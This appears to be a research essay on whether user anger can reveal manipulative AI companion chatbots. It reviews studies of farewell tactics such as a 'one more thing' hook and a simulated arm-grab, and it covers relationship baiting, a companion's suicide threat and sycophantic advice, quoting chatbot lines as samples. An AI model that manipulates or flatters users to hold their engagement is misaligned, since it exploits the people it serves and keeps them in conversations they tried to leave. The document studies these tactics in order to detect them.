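To find out what these answers do to people, the researchers recruited adults online and had each of them chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The analysis included 1,161 participants. When the time was up, a pop-up told them to send one of three stock farewells, such as "I'm going offline now". Jessie then replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit. (The experiment left out ignoring the goodbye.)

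An "End Conversation" button appeared after Jessie's reply. Participants could press it immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for the extra time but did not mention it beforehand, so the bonus gave participants no reason to stay.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 2.48 | 15.91 |
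| Withheld-information hook | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 17.39 | 97.79 |
| Restraint | "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | 1.59 | 16.06 | 63.25 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get ..." | 1.46 | 13.83 | 55.11 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?", plus a protest that the two of them had only begun to get acquainted | 0.98 | 10.52 | 43.10 |
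| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 9.89 | 41.73 |

All five tactics raised all three measures, and the hook raised them most. People who got the hook sent an average of 3.60 further messages, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye, which is nearly 16 times as many. The paper's abstract and the Harvard Gazette both give the figure as up to 14 times, which seems to count only the increase over the plain goodbye (3.37 ÷ 0.23 is about 14.7). Both multiples are large because hardly anyone replies to a plain goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook added about three messages and 82 seconds.

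How long people stayed also varied widely. After the restraint message, the standard deviation was 125 seconds, about twice the average. Since nobody can stay for less than zero seconds, a spread that wide usually means many people left quickly and a few stayed for several minutes.

Some of the increase may have little to do with manipulation. The plain goodbye closes the conversation, while each of the other replies includes something a polite person might answer. Anyone who wants to hear Jessie's "one more thing" has to send at least one message. An honest question, such as whether to save the chat, would probably have raised the count too. The experiment didn't include such a reply, so it can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of keeping a conversation open.

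Each tactic also had only one opening message. One hook De Freitas described to Karpas was a chatbot offering to show the user a selfie, and people may respond to that quite differently than to a vague promise to say something. A restraint message that didn't mention grabbing the user's arm might also provoke less resistance.

The participants also said goodbye because a pop-up told them to. Most of them presumably had no pressing reason to leave just then, so they may have been less angry than users who needed to go.

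### Why people kept typing

After the chat, participants recalled how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. They rated their anger, curiosity and guilt, and how enjoyable it had seemed to continue, on 100-point scales with three statements each. The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that tries to split an effect into the routes by which it came about. It rests on two equations:

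emotion = a × tactic + noise

engagement = b × emotion + c × tactic + noise

"Tactic" is 1 for people who got a particular manipulative reply and 0 for people who got the plain goodbye. The number a is how much the reply raised the emotion, and b is how much extra engagement went with each point of that emotion among people who got the same reply. Multiplying a by b gives the part of the effect that ran through the emotion, and c is the rest. If a clinging reply raised anger by 20 points and each point went with 0.02 extra messages, anger would account for 0.4 extra messages. The actual analysis included all four emotions at once, so b for each emotion measures its link to engagement with the other three held constant.

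Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that angry participants sent brief corrections and then left. If so, anger at a chatbot can first appear in the records as an increase in activity.

Curiosity explained the hook's effect on messages, words and time. After the needy message, the effect through curiosity went the other way and reduced engagement, perhaps because the neediness put people off and they cared less about what Jessie would say next. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

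The result for guilt may not apply to established users. The researchers doubted that a single short chat would create enough closeness for guilt to matter. According to the Harvard Gazette, an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. A plea such as "I need you" could work on those users mainly through guilt, in which case an auditor would find no hostile replies.

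The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment around it. Participants were randomly assigned to different replies, so the replies did cause the differences in engagement. But their anger was not randomly assigned, so the link between anger and engagement (b) is only a correlation. Participants also rated their feelings after the conversation had ended. Someone who had just argued with Jessie for five messages could easily remember the first reply as more infuriating than it had seemed at the time. In that case, the arguing would have produced the anger score, rather than the anger causing the arguing.

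The paper calls this anger "reactance-based", but the three statements measured only whether people felt angry, aggravated or mad. This experiment did not measure whether people felt their freedom was threatened, or record their negative thoughts. Reactance is a plausible explanation when a chatbot has just pretended to grab someone's arm. Anger also explained part of the hook's effect, so the hook must have made people slightly angrier than the plain goodbye did. Reactance is a less obvious explanation there, because people might just have found the hook tiresome.

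### What people typed

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant wrote back after Jessie's reply. They recorded whether each person reacted negatively, answered politely, continued out of curiosity or repeated that they were leaving. A conversation could fall into more than one category.

| Tactic | Negative reaction | Polite response | Continued out of curiosity |
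|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 32.6% | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Emotional neglect | 20.8% | 54.2% | 2.1% |
| Pressure to respond | 10.9% | 39.1% | 23.9% |
| Premature exit | 6.4% | 55.3% | 10.6% |
| Withheld-information hook | 4.1% | 22.4% | 100% |
| All five | 14.8% | 42.8% | 30.5% |

The restraint message drew replies such as "weirdo..." and "Are you threatening me?" When a chatbot pleaded that it existed solely for them, one person replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". After the hook, every participant in the sample showed curiosity, typically by asking what Jessie wanted to say.

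Polite replies were much more common than hostile ones. Jessie kept pleading in some conversations, and one participant, asked "Don't I matter to you at all?", assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Another, whom Jessie had tried to restrain, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". The users' messages alone would make these conversations look friendly. Yet 75.4% of the people in the sample repeated that they intended to leave, so many of the extra messages that count as engagement were further attempts to say goodbye, and repeated goodbyes may be a better sign of pressure than swearing.

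The overall figure of 14.8% is the study's closest measure of how often a manipulative message draws a hostile reply. Weighting the tactics by how often they appeared in the audit lowers it to about 13%. Even that is too high for a single message, because the sample excluded everyone who left without typing anything. The negative category also included mild discomfort, such as "Sorry that's a little creepy", which an automatic search for anger could easily miss.

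The coders looked only at replies to manipulative messages, not replies to the plain goodbye or to a chatbot that was merely annoying. The study therefore provides no false-alarm rate to compare with this hit rate.

### Five minutes or fifteen

A second live experiment tested whether the hook works only after people have had time to build a relationship with the companion. The 1,160 participants, drawn from a nationally representative US sample, talked with the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes and then got either the hook or a plain goodbye. The hook again led participants to send more messages, write more words and stay longer. The length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to its effect.

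Curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 after the hook in both groups, compared with 50 to 52 after the plain goodbye. Enjoyment averaged about 57 with or without the hook. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that people stayed without getting more pleasure from it. That seems right for the averages, but individuals' curiosity and enjoyment were closely correlated (0.74), so their effects are hard to separate completely.

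The hook kept people talking without reducing how much they expected to enjoy further conversation, so a satisfaction survey would probably have found nothing wrong. This experiment did not measure anger, and the difference between 5 and 15 minutes with a stranger is weak evidence of what happens after months.

### Would people quit the app?

After the first live experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit, where it drew 25 comments. People who had taken part called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive", and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who threatened suicide. They were angry or disturbed enough to complain in public, but a company that searched only its own chat records would miss these complaints.

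The Reddit thread led the researchers to study the longer-term risks for companies. They recruited another nationally representative US sample, with 1,137 people in the analysis, and asked them to imagine using an app from a fictional company called Companiona. Each person read a short exchange in which the user said "I'm going to head off now". The chatbot answered with either one of the same five manipulative replies as before or a new plain reply, "Okay. That's all for now".

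Participants then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app (churn intent) and to criticise it or warn others (negative word of mouth). The table gives the average ratings out of 100, with each tactic's difference from the plain reply in standard deviations.

| Tactic | Churn intent | Difference | Negative word of mouth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | 45.62 | | 35.47 | |
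| Restraint | 73.80 | 0.96 | 67.31 | 1.21 |
| Emotional neglect | 69.99 | 0.80 | 62.05 | 1.00 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.17 | 0.49 | 52.01 | 0.65 |
| Premature exit | 47.89 | 0.08 | 39.19 | 0.14 |
| Withheld-information hook | 42.95 | –0.09 | 35.57 | 0.00 |

Restraint and neglect had large effects, and pressure to respond had a moderate one. Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen person who read the restraint message would report higher churn intent than a randomly chosen person who read the plain reply about 75% of the time. Premature exit and the hook had no reliable effect on either measure. Any increase in churn intent from the hook was probably no more than about 4 points, whereas restraint added 28.

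People who read the plain reply still averaged 45.62 for churn intent, close to the middle of the scale. Many of them apparently had little interest in using a companion app to begin with. One person's high score is therefore weak evidence of what the chatbot did, and only the differences between groups are useful.

The researchers also asked whether the company should be liable and whether it deserved to be sued. Restraint and neglect raised both ratings. Restraint, for example, scored 37.44 on deserving to be sued, compared with 16.61 for the plain reply. Premature exit slightly raised perceived liability but affected no other measure. Because the analysis included twenty comparisons, that one modest difference could easily be due to chance.

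Perceived manipulation helped to explain all of these judgements for every tactic. It was the only factor that explained judgements about suing across all the tactics, which suggests that people distinguish manipulation from rudeness when they think about legal blame. Churn intent was less specific to manipulation. For two of the tactics, restraint and pressure to respond, the negative tone of the message explained about as much of the wish to quit as perceived manipulation did. A rise in cancellations might therefore come from an unpleasant chatbot as well as from a manipulative one, much as blunt dietary advice angered people in the experiment by Cox and colleagues.

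The plain reply may also have made the gentler tactics, the hook and the premature exit, look better than they are. The researchers made it more neutral than the warm goodbye in the live experiment, to check their earlier results. But "Okay. That's all for now" is rather cold coming from a companion. If it put some readers off, comparing the two tactics with a kind goodbye might have revealed a small negative effect.

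### The most effective tactic and the most resented

The live experiment and the reading experiment used the same five messages, so we can compare how well each message kept people in the chat and how much people resented it. The first and last columns of numbers show differences from the plain reply, measured in standard deviations.

| Tactic | Effect on messages sent (live chat) | Negative reactions (live chat) | Effect on churn intent (readers) |
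|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld-information hook | 1.31 | 4.1% | –0.09 |
| Pressure to respond | 0.67 | 10.9% | 0.49 |
| Restraint | 0.61 | 32.6% | 0.96 |
| Premature exit | 0.53 | 6.4% | 0.08 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.43 | 20.8% | 0.80 |

The hook drew the most messages and the lowest churn intent, while neglect drew the fewest messages and the second-highest churn intent. The rank correlation between the two orderings is –0.5, on a scale from 1 (identical) to –1 (reversed), so tactics that drew more messages tended to produce lower churn intent among readers.

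With only five tactics, this correlation is just an illustration. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this negative would still occur about 22% of the time. Ranking the tactics by the average number of messages, without adjusting for spread, puts restraint above pressure and changes the correlation to –0.3. Leaving out the hook brings it to zero. The data therefore support the claim that the hook was the most effective at keeping people in the conversation and didn't measurably reduce goodwill toward the company. Restraint was both fairly effective and widely disliked, so the data don't support a general rule that effective manipulation causes no resentment.

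The two right-hand columns agree much better. The five tactics rank in the same order by negative reactions in the live chat as by churn intent among readers, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Negative word of mouth follows that order too. This is encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that hostile replies and the wish to quit respond to the same features of a message. But it also means that both signals miss the same tactics, so an auditor who adds cancellations to angry replies will not recover the hooks that the angry replies missed. Premature exit and the hook together made up 46% of the tactics that coders found in the audit.

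The agreement concerns tactics, but an auditor has to deal with individual users. No participant got angry with a chatbot and then had the chance to give it up. The people who snapped at Jessie had no account to cancel, and the people who said they would quit Companiona had only read two lines of text about an app that did not exist. Users who argue may be attached to their companions and stay, while others say nothing and cancel, and the group averages could still look exactly the same. Stated intentions are also an uncertain guide to action, particularly when quitting an imaginary app has no consequences and quitting a real one might mean losing a confidant.

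### Whether people notice the hook

De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses the hook. The reading experiment seems to contradict this, because participants rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the plain reply.

Both could be true. The readers had a single line to read and a questionnaire that asked about manipulation, while a person in the middle of a conversation has neither and is wondering what Jessie is about to say. Even the readers who noticed something were not, as a group, more likely to want to quit. In their answers, perceived manipulation raised churn intent after the hook, but total churn intent did not rise, so something else about the message must have offset the increase. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that its polite and positive tone softened the reaction. Noticing a tactic and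 resenting it are separate steps in the chain from message to alarm, and the hook can prompt the first without the second.

People who notice the manipulation may still engage less. In an announcement for a talk in April 2026, De Freitas and colleagues added the finding that "perceived manipulative intent suppresses curiosity-driven engagement", which they describe as a cognitive defence. De Freitas (2026) repeated it in *The Prompt* in August. Neither announcement gives the size of the effect, so it is unclear whether people who notice leave at once or just send fewer messages before leaving.

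The finding makes sense, since a promise of "one more thing" is less intriguing to someone who suspects the chatbot has nothing more to offer. But it does little to help detect manipulation from user anger, because a user who recognises the hook, loses interest and closes the app leaves the same trace as one who got a plain goodbye.

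## What angry users do next: argue, stay or leave

According to the proposal, an angry user will send a hostile reply or cancel an account. These reactions are very different because someone who sends a hostile reply is still using the product, and may be using it more than they otherwise would.

### Why anger moves people towards its source

Anger often arises when something blocks a goal that a person expected to reach, and it then strengthens their urge to act, which psychologists call approach motivation. Someone who loses money in a vending machine, for example, may try another way to get the chocolate out before giving up. An angry user may therefore not back away from a chatbot as a frightened one would. *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion* (Harmon-Jones et al., 2017) reviews the evidence against linking all negative feelings with avoidance, as most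 theories of emotion did until the 1990s. In one experiment, rats motivated to attack crossed an electrified grid to reach another rat, but rats that fought only in self-defence did not.

It isn't obvious what this predicts when a user says goodbye. If the blocked goal is leaving, anger should help the user leave, but there is no physical obstacle to overcome because a chatbot can't really stop anyone from closing an app. It can withhold acknowledgement that the user is going, and a user who wants that acknowledgement has to stay and argue for it.

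People also need to believe that acting will help. Harmon-Jones and colleagues describe another experiment in which participants who thought they could improve an infuriating situation showed more activity on the left side of the frontal cortex, a common proxy for approach motivation. Participants who thought they could do nothing reported being just as angry but did not show this pattern. A user who has told a chatbot to stop ten times may likewise give up asking while still being furious.

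*Issues in localization of brain function* describes some psychologists' objection that linking anger with approach is too simple, because anger has properties of both approach and avoidance. A 2023 experiment, *Can action tendencies be counteracted by inducing incompatible emotions?*, fits that objection fairly well. Making anxious participants angry increased their tendency to approach a threat on one kind of measure, but did not reduce their tendency to avoid it. An angry user may therefore want to shout at the chatbot and get away from it at the same time.

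Most laboratory studies of aggression can't show whether the urge to retaliate or the urge to leave is stronger, because participants have no way to leave. *Hit or Run* (Beyer, Buades-Rotger and colleagues, 2017) gave them one. Participants played Frodo from *The Lord of the Rings* in a reaction game against two opponents, and the winner of each round blasted the loser with an unpleasant noise. One opponent consistently chose louder blasts than the other. Before each of the 40 rounds, participants could skip the encounter by putting on the ring, up to ten times in all.

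The 27 women in the first experiment chose louder blasts for the harsh opponent than for the mild one (4.0 against 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 8). They skipped 3.3 rounds against the harsh opponent and 2.6 against the mild one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 34 people, Beyer and colleagues changed the game so that escaping made more sense, and participants then avoided the harsh opponent more. The groups were small and nobody was attached to the harsh opponent, but the results suggest that provoked people retaliate readily and leave mainly when leaving seems worthwhile.

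### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* distinguishes two responses to a product that gets worse. Customers can stop buying it (exit), or they can complain to try to get it improved (voice). Chatbot users exit when they cancel a subscription and use voice when they tell the chatbot to stop pleading.

Anger seems to encourage both arguing and leaving. Bougie, Pieters and Zeelenberg (2003), in *Angry customers don't come back, they get back*, found that anger differs from dissatisfaction and helps explain how dissatisfied customers behave after bad service. *Reaching the Boiling Point* used imaginary failures in a bank and a shop. Angrier participants were more likely to say that they would complain, take the matter to a third party and not buy again. Because the failures were imaginary, these results have the same weakness as the churn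 intentions of people who read about a fictional companion app.

Whether people leave or complain depends partly on where else they can go. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) studied tweets to major US airlines and found that complaints rose when quality fell, especially where one airline dominated. Users attached to a companion chatbot have a similar lack of alternatives, since no rival app offers the same character with the same shared history. By this reasoning, the most attached users should argue more and leave less.

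A complaint typed to a chatbot may never reach anyone who can act on it. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed 800 Google Play reviews that complained of unwanted sexual behaviour by Replika. The researchers used a language model to search 35,105 reviews and removed its mistakes by hand. Reviewers described telling the chatbot to stop, downvoting its replies and finally pleading with the developers. In 85 of the reviews, users reported failures of safety features such as downvoting, stop commands or a "friend" setting. In 93, users objected to romantic or sexual approaches that led to an offer of a paid subscription.

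The share of reviews with such complaints followed changes in the product. It surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, including erotic ones. It peaked that December and fell after the developers restricted sexual features. This is good evidence that complaints can reveal a change in a chatbot's behaviour. But even at the peak, they made up less than 3% of the month's reviews, so a company that looked only at its average rating could have missed them.

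### Quarrels that use up free messages

Some chatbots start quarrels by manufacturing an argument or inventing drama that draws the user in. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this baiting and gives examples of chatbots that accuse users of not "really" loving them or of secretly being interested in someone else. The tactic exploits the ordinary impulses to defend oneself against a false accusation and to make peace after a row, since the user has to keep typing to do either.

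*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a 23-year-old woman whose AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, so that she had to win him back. Her app allowed a limited number of free messages a day, and she noticed that "when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast". After that, she had to pay to continue the reconciliation.

This is almost the opposite of what we would expect under the proposal. The user is angry and the chatbot seems manipulative, but according to the records she sent many more messages and then paid. A company that relied on churn as a signal would count her as a satisfied customer.

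Nobody has shown that the company planned this, and with a message limit, users pay for any long conversation. Some users may also enjoy a little drama in a role-play. The position paper by Hiniker and colleagues draws on interviews, chat logs and their own test conversations, but does not estimate how common baiting is.

### Sixteen romances with an AI

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* is based on interviews with 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid, while others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Thirteen also took part in a diary study, in which they picked out important moments from their old conversations and shared parts of their chat histories.

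*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper on the same group, reports that 13 of the 16 had conflicts with their companions. Seven had broken up with them, and five of the seven later went back.

Four participants described unwelcome jealousy, sexual advances or baiting, and three of the four were still in the relationship when the researchers spoke to them:

- A 21-year-old woman on Character.ai told her companion to "shut up" when it made sexual remarks. It apologised and then did the same thing again. It also insulted her and objected to her clothes. When she tried to break up, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She left, and is now afraid to try another AI relationship.
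- A 20-year-old woman on the app Maoxiang argued with her companion about its habit of turning every topic to sex. It also accused her of being unfaithful because a male student sat next to her in a role-played lecture. She found this "completely unreasonable" but stayed.
- Another 21-year-old on Character.ai received jealous phone notifications while visiting her human boyfriend. She placated the companion by calling him "my boy best friend". She stayed too, though she was trying to break away.
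- The woman whose quarrels used up her free messages also stayed, and thought her companion "probably really did love me".

The first woman's case comes closest to the pattern the proposal relies on, because she objected, endured more of the same and left. But she described the suicide threat as frightening, and a search for angry words might miss a frightened reply. The response of the woman with the human boyfriend fits neither exit nor voice very well. She changed what she told the chatbot to avoid conflict, and her edited messages would look friendly in the records.

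Hiniker and colleagues describe a user whose companion kept writing things like "Don't abandon me". The user sometimes comforted it and sometimes pressed "regenerate" to replace the reply. Pressing the button rejects a message without hostile words, so it could be a useful sign of discomfort. But the user felt bad about pressing it, so guilt may make such signals rarer among people who are fond of their companions.

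Pressure could also affect users without an argument. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app after an exam said that the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". She eventually ended the relationship, but mainly because it lacked the depth of time spent with another person.

Other participants gave similarly ordinary reasons for ending or drifting away from their relationships. One no longer needed a companion after his exams, and another had recovered from a breakup with a human partner. People also left because of memory failures and lost conversations. Leaving could be hard even for someone who wanted to go. The Maoxiang user once stopped talking to her companion because she doubted that its affection was genuine, but she could stay away for only a few days. She said that being without it "feels like taking drugs".

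A companion could even annoy a user by not pressing her to stay. During a quarrel, the woman with the message limit told her AI boyfriend that she was going to bed. It replied "Goodnight", which upset her more. The farewell experiments used a plain goodbye as the harmless comparison, but it can feel like indifference to someone who wants a partner to try to stop her leaving.

These cases show that angry users sometimes stay, but we can't use them to estimate how often. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and contacted some people who had already posted about their relationships. Someone who found a chatbot creepy and deleted it on the first evening would probably not be in those communities. Strong attachment also seems to be unusual. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a US and UK survey in which fewer than 10% of people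 aged 25 to 34 felt emotionally attached to an AI, the highest rate of any age group. Most users therefore have less reason to put up with a jealous chatbot than these participants did.

### What a cancelled account records

No published study appears to have tracked whether real users of a companion app cancel their accounts after a manipulative message. No one seems to have checked how many people who say they would quit such an app actually do. The churn intentions in the farewell research therefore can't yet be used to estimate how many users would leave.

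The available figures cover AI apps in general. RevenueCat, which manages subscriptions for app developers, found that annual subscriptions to AI-powered apps churn 30% faster at the median than subscriptions to other apps, according to AIChief's *AI apps fail to retain users long term, report finds*. The comparison doesn't show why people left, but it suggests that an auditor would be looking for departures caused by manipulation among many ordinary ones.

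Suppose a companion app has 10,000 subscribers and loses 8% of them, or 800 people, in a normal month. It then starts sending a clinging reply when users say goodbye. The reply reaches 2,500 subscribers and raises their chance of quitting that month from 8% to 10%, so the app loses 850 people instead of 800. About 94% of those who quit would have done so anyway. Quitting has risen by a quarter among the people who received the reply, but the total has risen by only about 6%. That increase is easy to miss, because chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about 27 people in either direction, and a price rise or a popular new rival could move it much further.

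The date a user cancels is a poor guide to why they left. Someone with an annual subscription may stop opening the app in March and cancel only when a renewal notice arrives in November. An auditor who looks for the cause around the cancellation date could then be looking at the wrong month. Free users have no subscription to cancel, so the company has to decide how many days of inactivity count as leaving.

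Any such rule will misclassify people who come back. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study returned to a companion platform after about a year because he was lonely. Another gave up Kindroid out of shame and also returned out of loneliness. If the company counts 30 days of inactivity as churn, it will record the man who stayed away for a year as a lost customer and then as a regained one, and neither record shows whether the chatbot manipulated him. The Replika user who had deleted her companion logged in again years later to find old chats for the researchers, and the companion told her it had missed her. The company's records may well count that login as a successful return.

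Low churn can hide dissatisfaction, because users who would lose their shared history with a companion by leaving may stay even though they dislike how the chatbot treats them. Those who do leave may be angry with someone other than the chatbot. Most of the participants distinguished their companion from the company behind it and blamed bad experiences on the company or on regulation, so a cancellation may be a protest against a product change.

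### When the people who object have gone

Departures also distort the anger rate among the users who remain. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts how Hirschman noticed a version of this problem on the Nigerian railways. When the railways performed badly, the businesses that would have pressed managers hardest to improve moved their freight to trucks. The lost revenue didn't worry the managers much because the government subsidised the railways.

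For a chatbot, imagine 1,000 users who each have the same number of sessions. Of these, 200 are sensitive to pressure and show anger in 30% of their sessions. The other 800 are tolerant and show it in 2%. The average is:

(200 × 30% + 800 × 2%) ÷ 1,000 = 7.6%

Now suppose that 150 of the sensitive users leave. The average among the remaining 850 is:

(50 × 30% + 800 × 2%) ÷ 850 ≈ 3.6%

The anger rate has fallen by more than half, although the model is the same and no individual user has become happier. A manager who had just released a supposedly gentler version could easily attribute the drop to it. The table shows how this and some other changes affect the average.

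| Situation | Sensitive users | Tolerant users | Average anger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 at 30% | 800 at 2% | 7.6% |
| 150 sensitive users leave | 50 at 30% | 800 at 2% | 3.6% |
| They leave, and 150 newcomers with the original mix replace them | 80 at 30% | 920 at 2% | 4.2% |
| They leave, and the chatbot makes everyone else angry half as often again | 50 at 45% | 800 at 3% | 5.5% |
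| 400 tolerant users leave instead | 200 at 30% | 400 at 2% | 11.3% |

The fourth row is the most worrying because the chatbot has become worse for every remaining user, yet the average is still lower than at the start. New users don't solve the problem quickly, because the people they replaced were all sensitive and only a fifth of the new users are.

The last row matters because nobody knows which users of companion apps leave first. If the sensitive users are also the most attached, as some people in the diary study seem to have been, they may stay and argue while indifferent users leave. The anger rate would then rise even if the chatbot had not changed.

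An auditor can correct for this by following the same people over time. In the original example, the 850 users who stayed had an average anger rate of 3.6% both before and after the others left. The 150 who left had a rate of 30%, which should prompt someone to read their last conversations, if the company still has them. Deleting users' chats when they close their accounts is good for privacy, but it would remove the records of the people who objected most.

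## Influence that users like or do not notice

The users in that example were angry before they left. An auditor faces a harder problem when a chatbot manipulates people without making them angry. Some users see no threat to their freedom, because the influence is subtle or looks like something else. Others know that the chatbot is influencing them and welcome it, often because they asked for its opinion. The withheld-information hook seems to involve some of both, since people were curious to hear the rest and few resented it.

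### A form that is hard to decline

Some of the best evidence on unnoticed influence comes from web design. Dark patterns are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into doing something. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested how well these work on American consumers. Participants took a survey and were then offered a data protection and identity theft plan. They believed that their own money was at stake, according to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article about the research. The researchers never charged them and explained the deception at the end.

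The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, accepting was the recommended and preselected option, and anyone who wanted to decline had to click through further screens and give a reason. The aggressive version added warnings about identity theft, which people could not skip for several seconds, and a confusingly worded final question. In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) gives the share of people who accepted:

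| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

Afterwards, Luguri and Strahilevitz asked participants about their mood, their interest in a follow-up study and how free they had felt to refuse the plan. The last question comes close to measuring perceived threat to freedom. They found that the aggressive version, but not the mild one, provoked a strong backlash.

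The drop-out rates show the same pattern. For the aggressive version, acceptance was 42% among people who finished the survey but 37% among those who started it, so about 12% must have quit partway (1 – 37/42). The same calculation gives about 4% for the mild version, although both figures are rough because the published rates are rounded. Quitting the survey is the closest thing to churn in this experiment. An auditor who watched for bad moods and departures would therefore have caught the aggressive version and probably missed the mild one, even though the mild one more than doubled sign-ups.

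People also have trouble telling when a mild design has influenced them. Out of every 1,000 people, about 260 would accept the plan in the mild version and 110 in the control version. The design therefore accounts for roughly 150 of the 260 acceptances, but nobody can tell which 150. Each of the 260 can reasonably believe that they just wanted the plan, because they cannot know what they would have done in the control version. The mild version resembles the polite dietary advice chatbot in this respect, which people liked best and which also changed the most plans.

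Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones. If chatbots have similar effects, a signal based on anger would miss a kind of manipulation that affects less educated people most.

The experiment may underestimate how much anger a mild dark pattern eventually causes. Participants never had to pay, so none of them found a charge on a bank statement for a service they didn't remember wanting. Customers who found such a charge would get angry later and complain to the billing department. When someone's opinions are influenced, there is usually no charge to alert them to it.

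### Advice that seems objective

A chatbot's advice can also steer people without their noticing. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,405 US participants.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the behaviour or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The other varied whether participants thought an AI or a human had written it, although the wording was identical.

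In the remaining experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic one endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after sycophantic replies.

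| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | –1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to an AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | –1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | –0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels than about someone else's. Even so, a single conversation made people feel about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. In their messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

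Many participants do not seem to have noticed that the sycophantic chatbots were taking their side. They often described the chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots merely echoed what they had said. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective. Reactance theory predicts little resistance here, because obvious persuasive intent is one trigger of resistance, and people who think they are getting a neutral second opinion do not see any.

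When people were told that an AI had written the advice, they trusted it less and rated it lower than when they thought a human had written it, but it changed their judgement of the dispute about as much. General distrust of AI therefore doesn't seem to protect people. A label identifies the author, but people would also need to know that the advice was slanted, and in which direction.

The warm and machine-like replies also influenced people's judgement about equally. An auditor can easily search for gushing language, but a dry sentence that tells a user they did the right thing might do as much harm, and it would be harder to find and less likely to put anyone off.

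Similar steering can occur when people write with a model's help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which a writing assistant with built-in opinions shifted the opinions people expressed in their text. Writers choose whether to accept each suggested phrase, so they may never feel pushed.

Advertising inside a chatbot's answers could work in much the same way. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon and gets one good suggestion, which the hotel has paid for. The user can't compare it with the answer they would have got without the payment, just as the people who signed up for the identity theft plan couldn't compare their form with a plain one. The user might be furious if they learned about the payment, but until then an auditor looking for angry replies would find none in the conversation.

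### The chatbot that people prefer

Across the three experiments, participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported a 9% increase from two of the three experiments. The extra experiment, which reused some of the same replies, supports that finding and suggests a somewhat larger effect. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rating its ability and integrity 6% to 9% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

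A company that compared these two chatbots by satisfaction or intention to return would conclude that the sycophantic one was better. If irritation follows the same pattern as the ratings, the critical chatbot will annoy more people, and an auditor who relies on user anger will investigate it instead of the sycophantic one.

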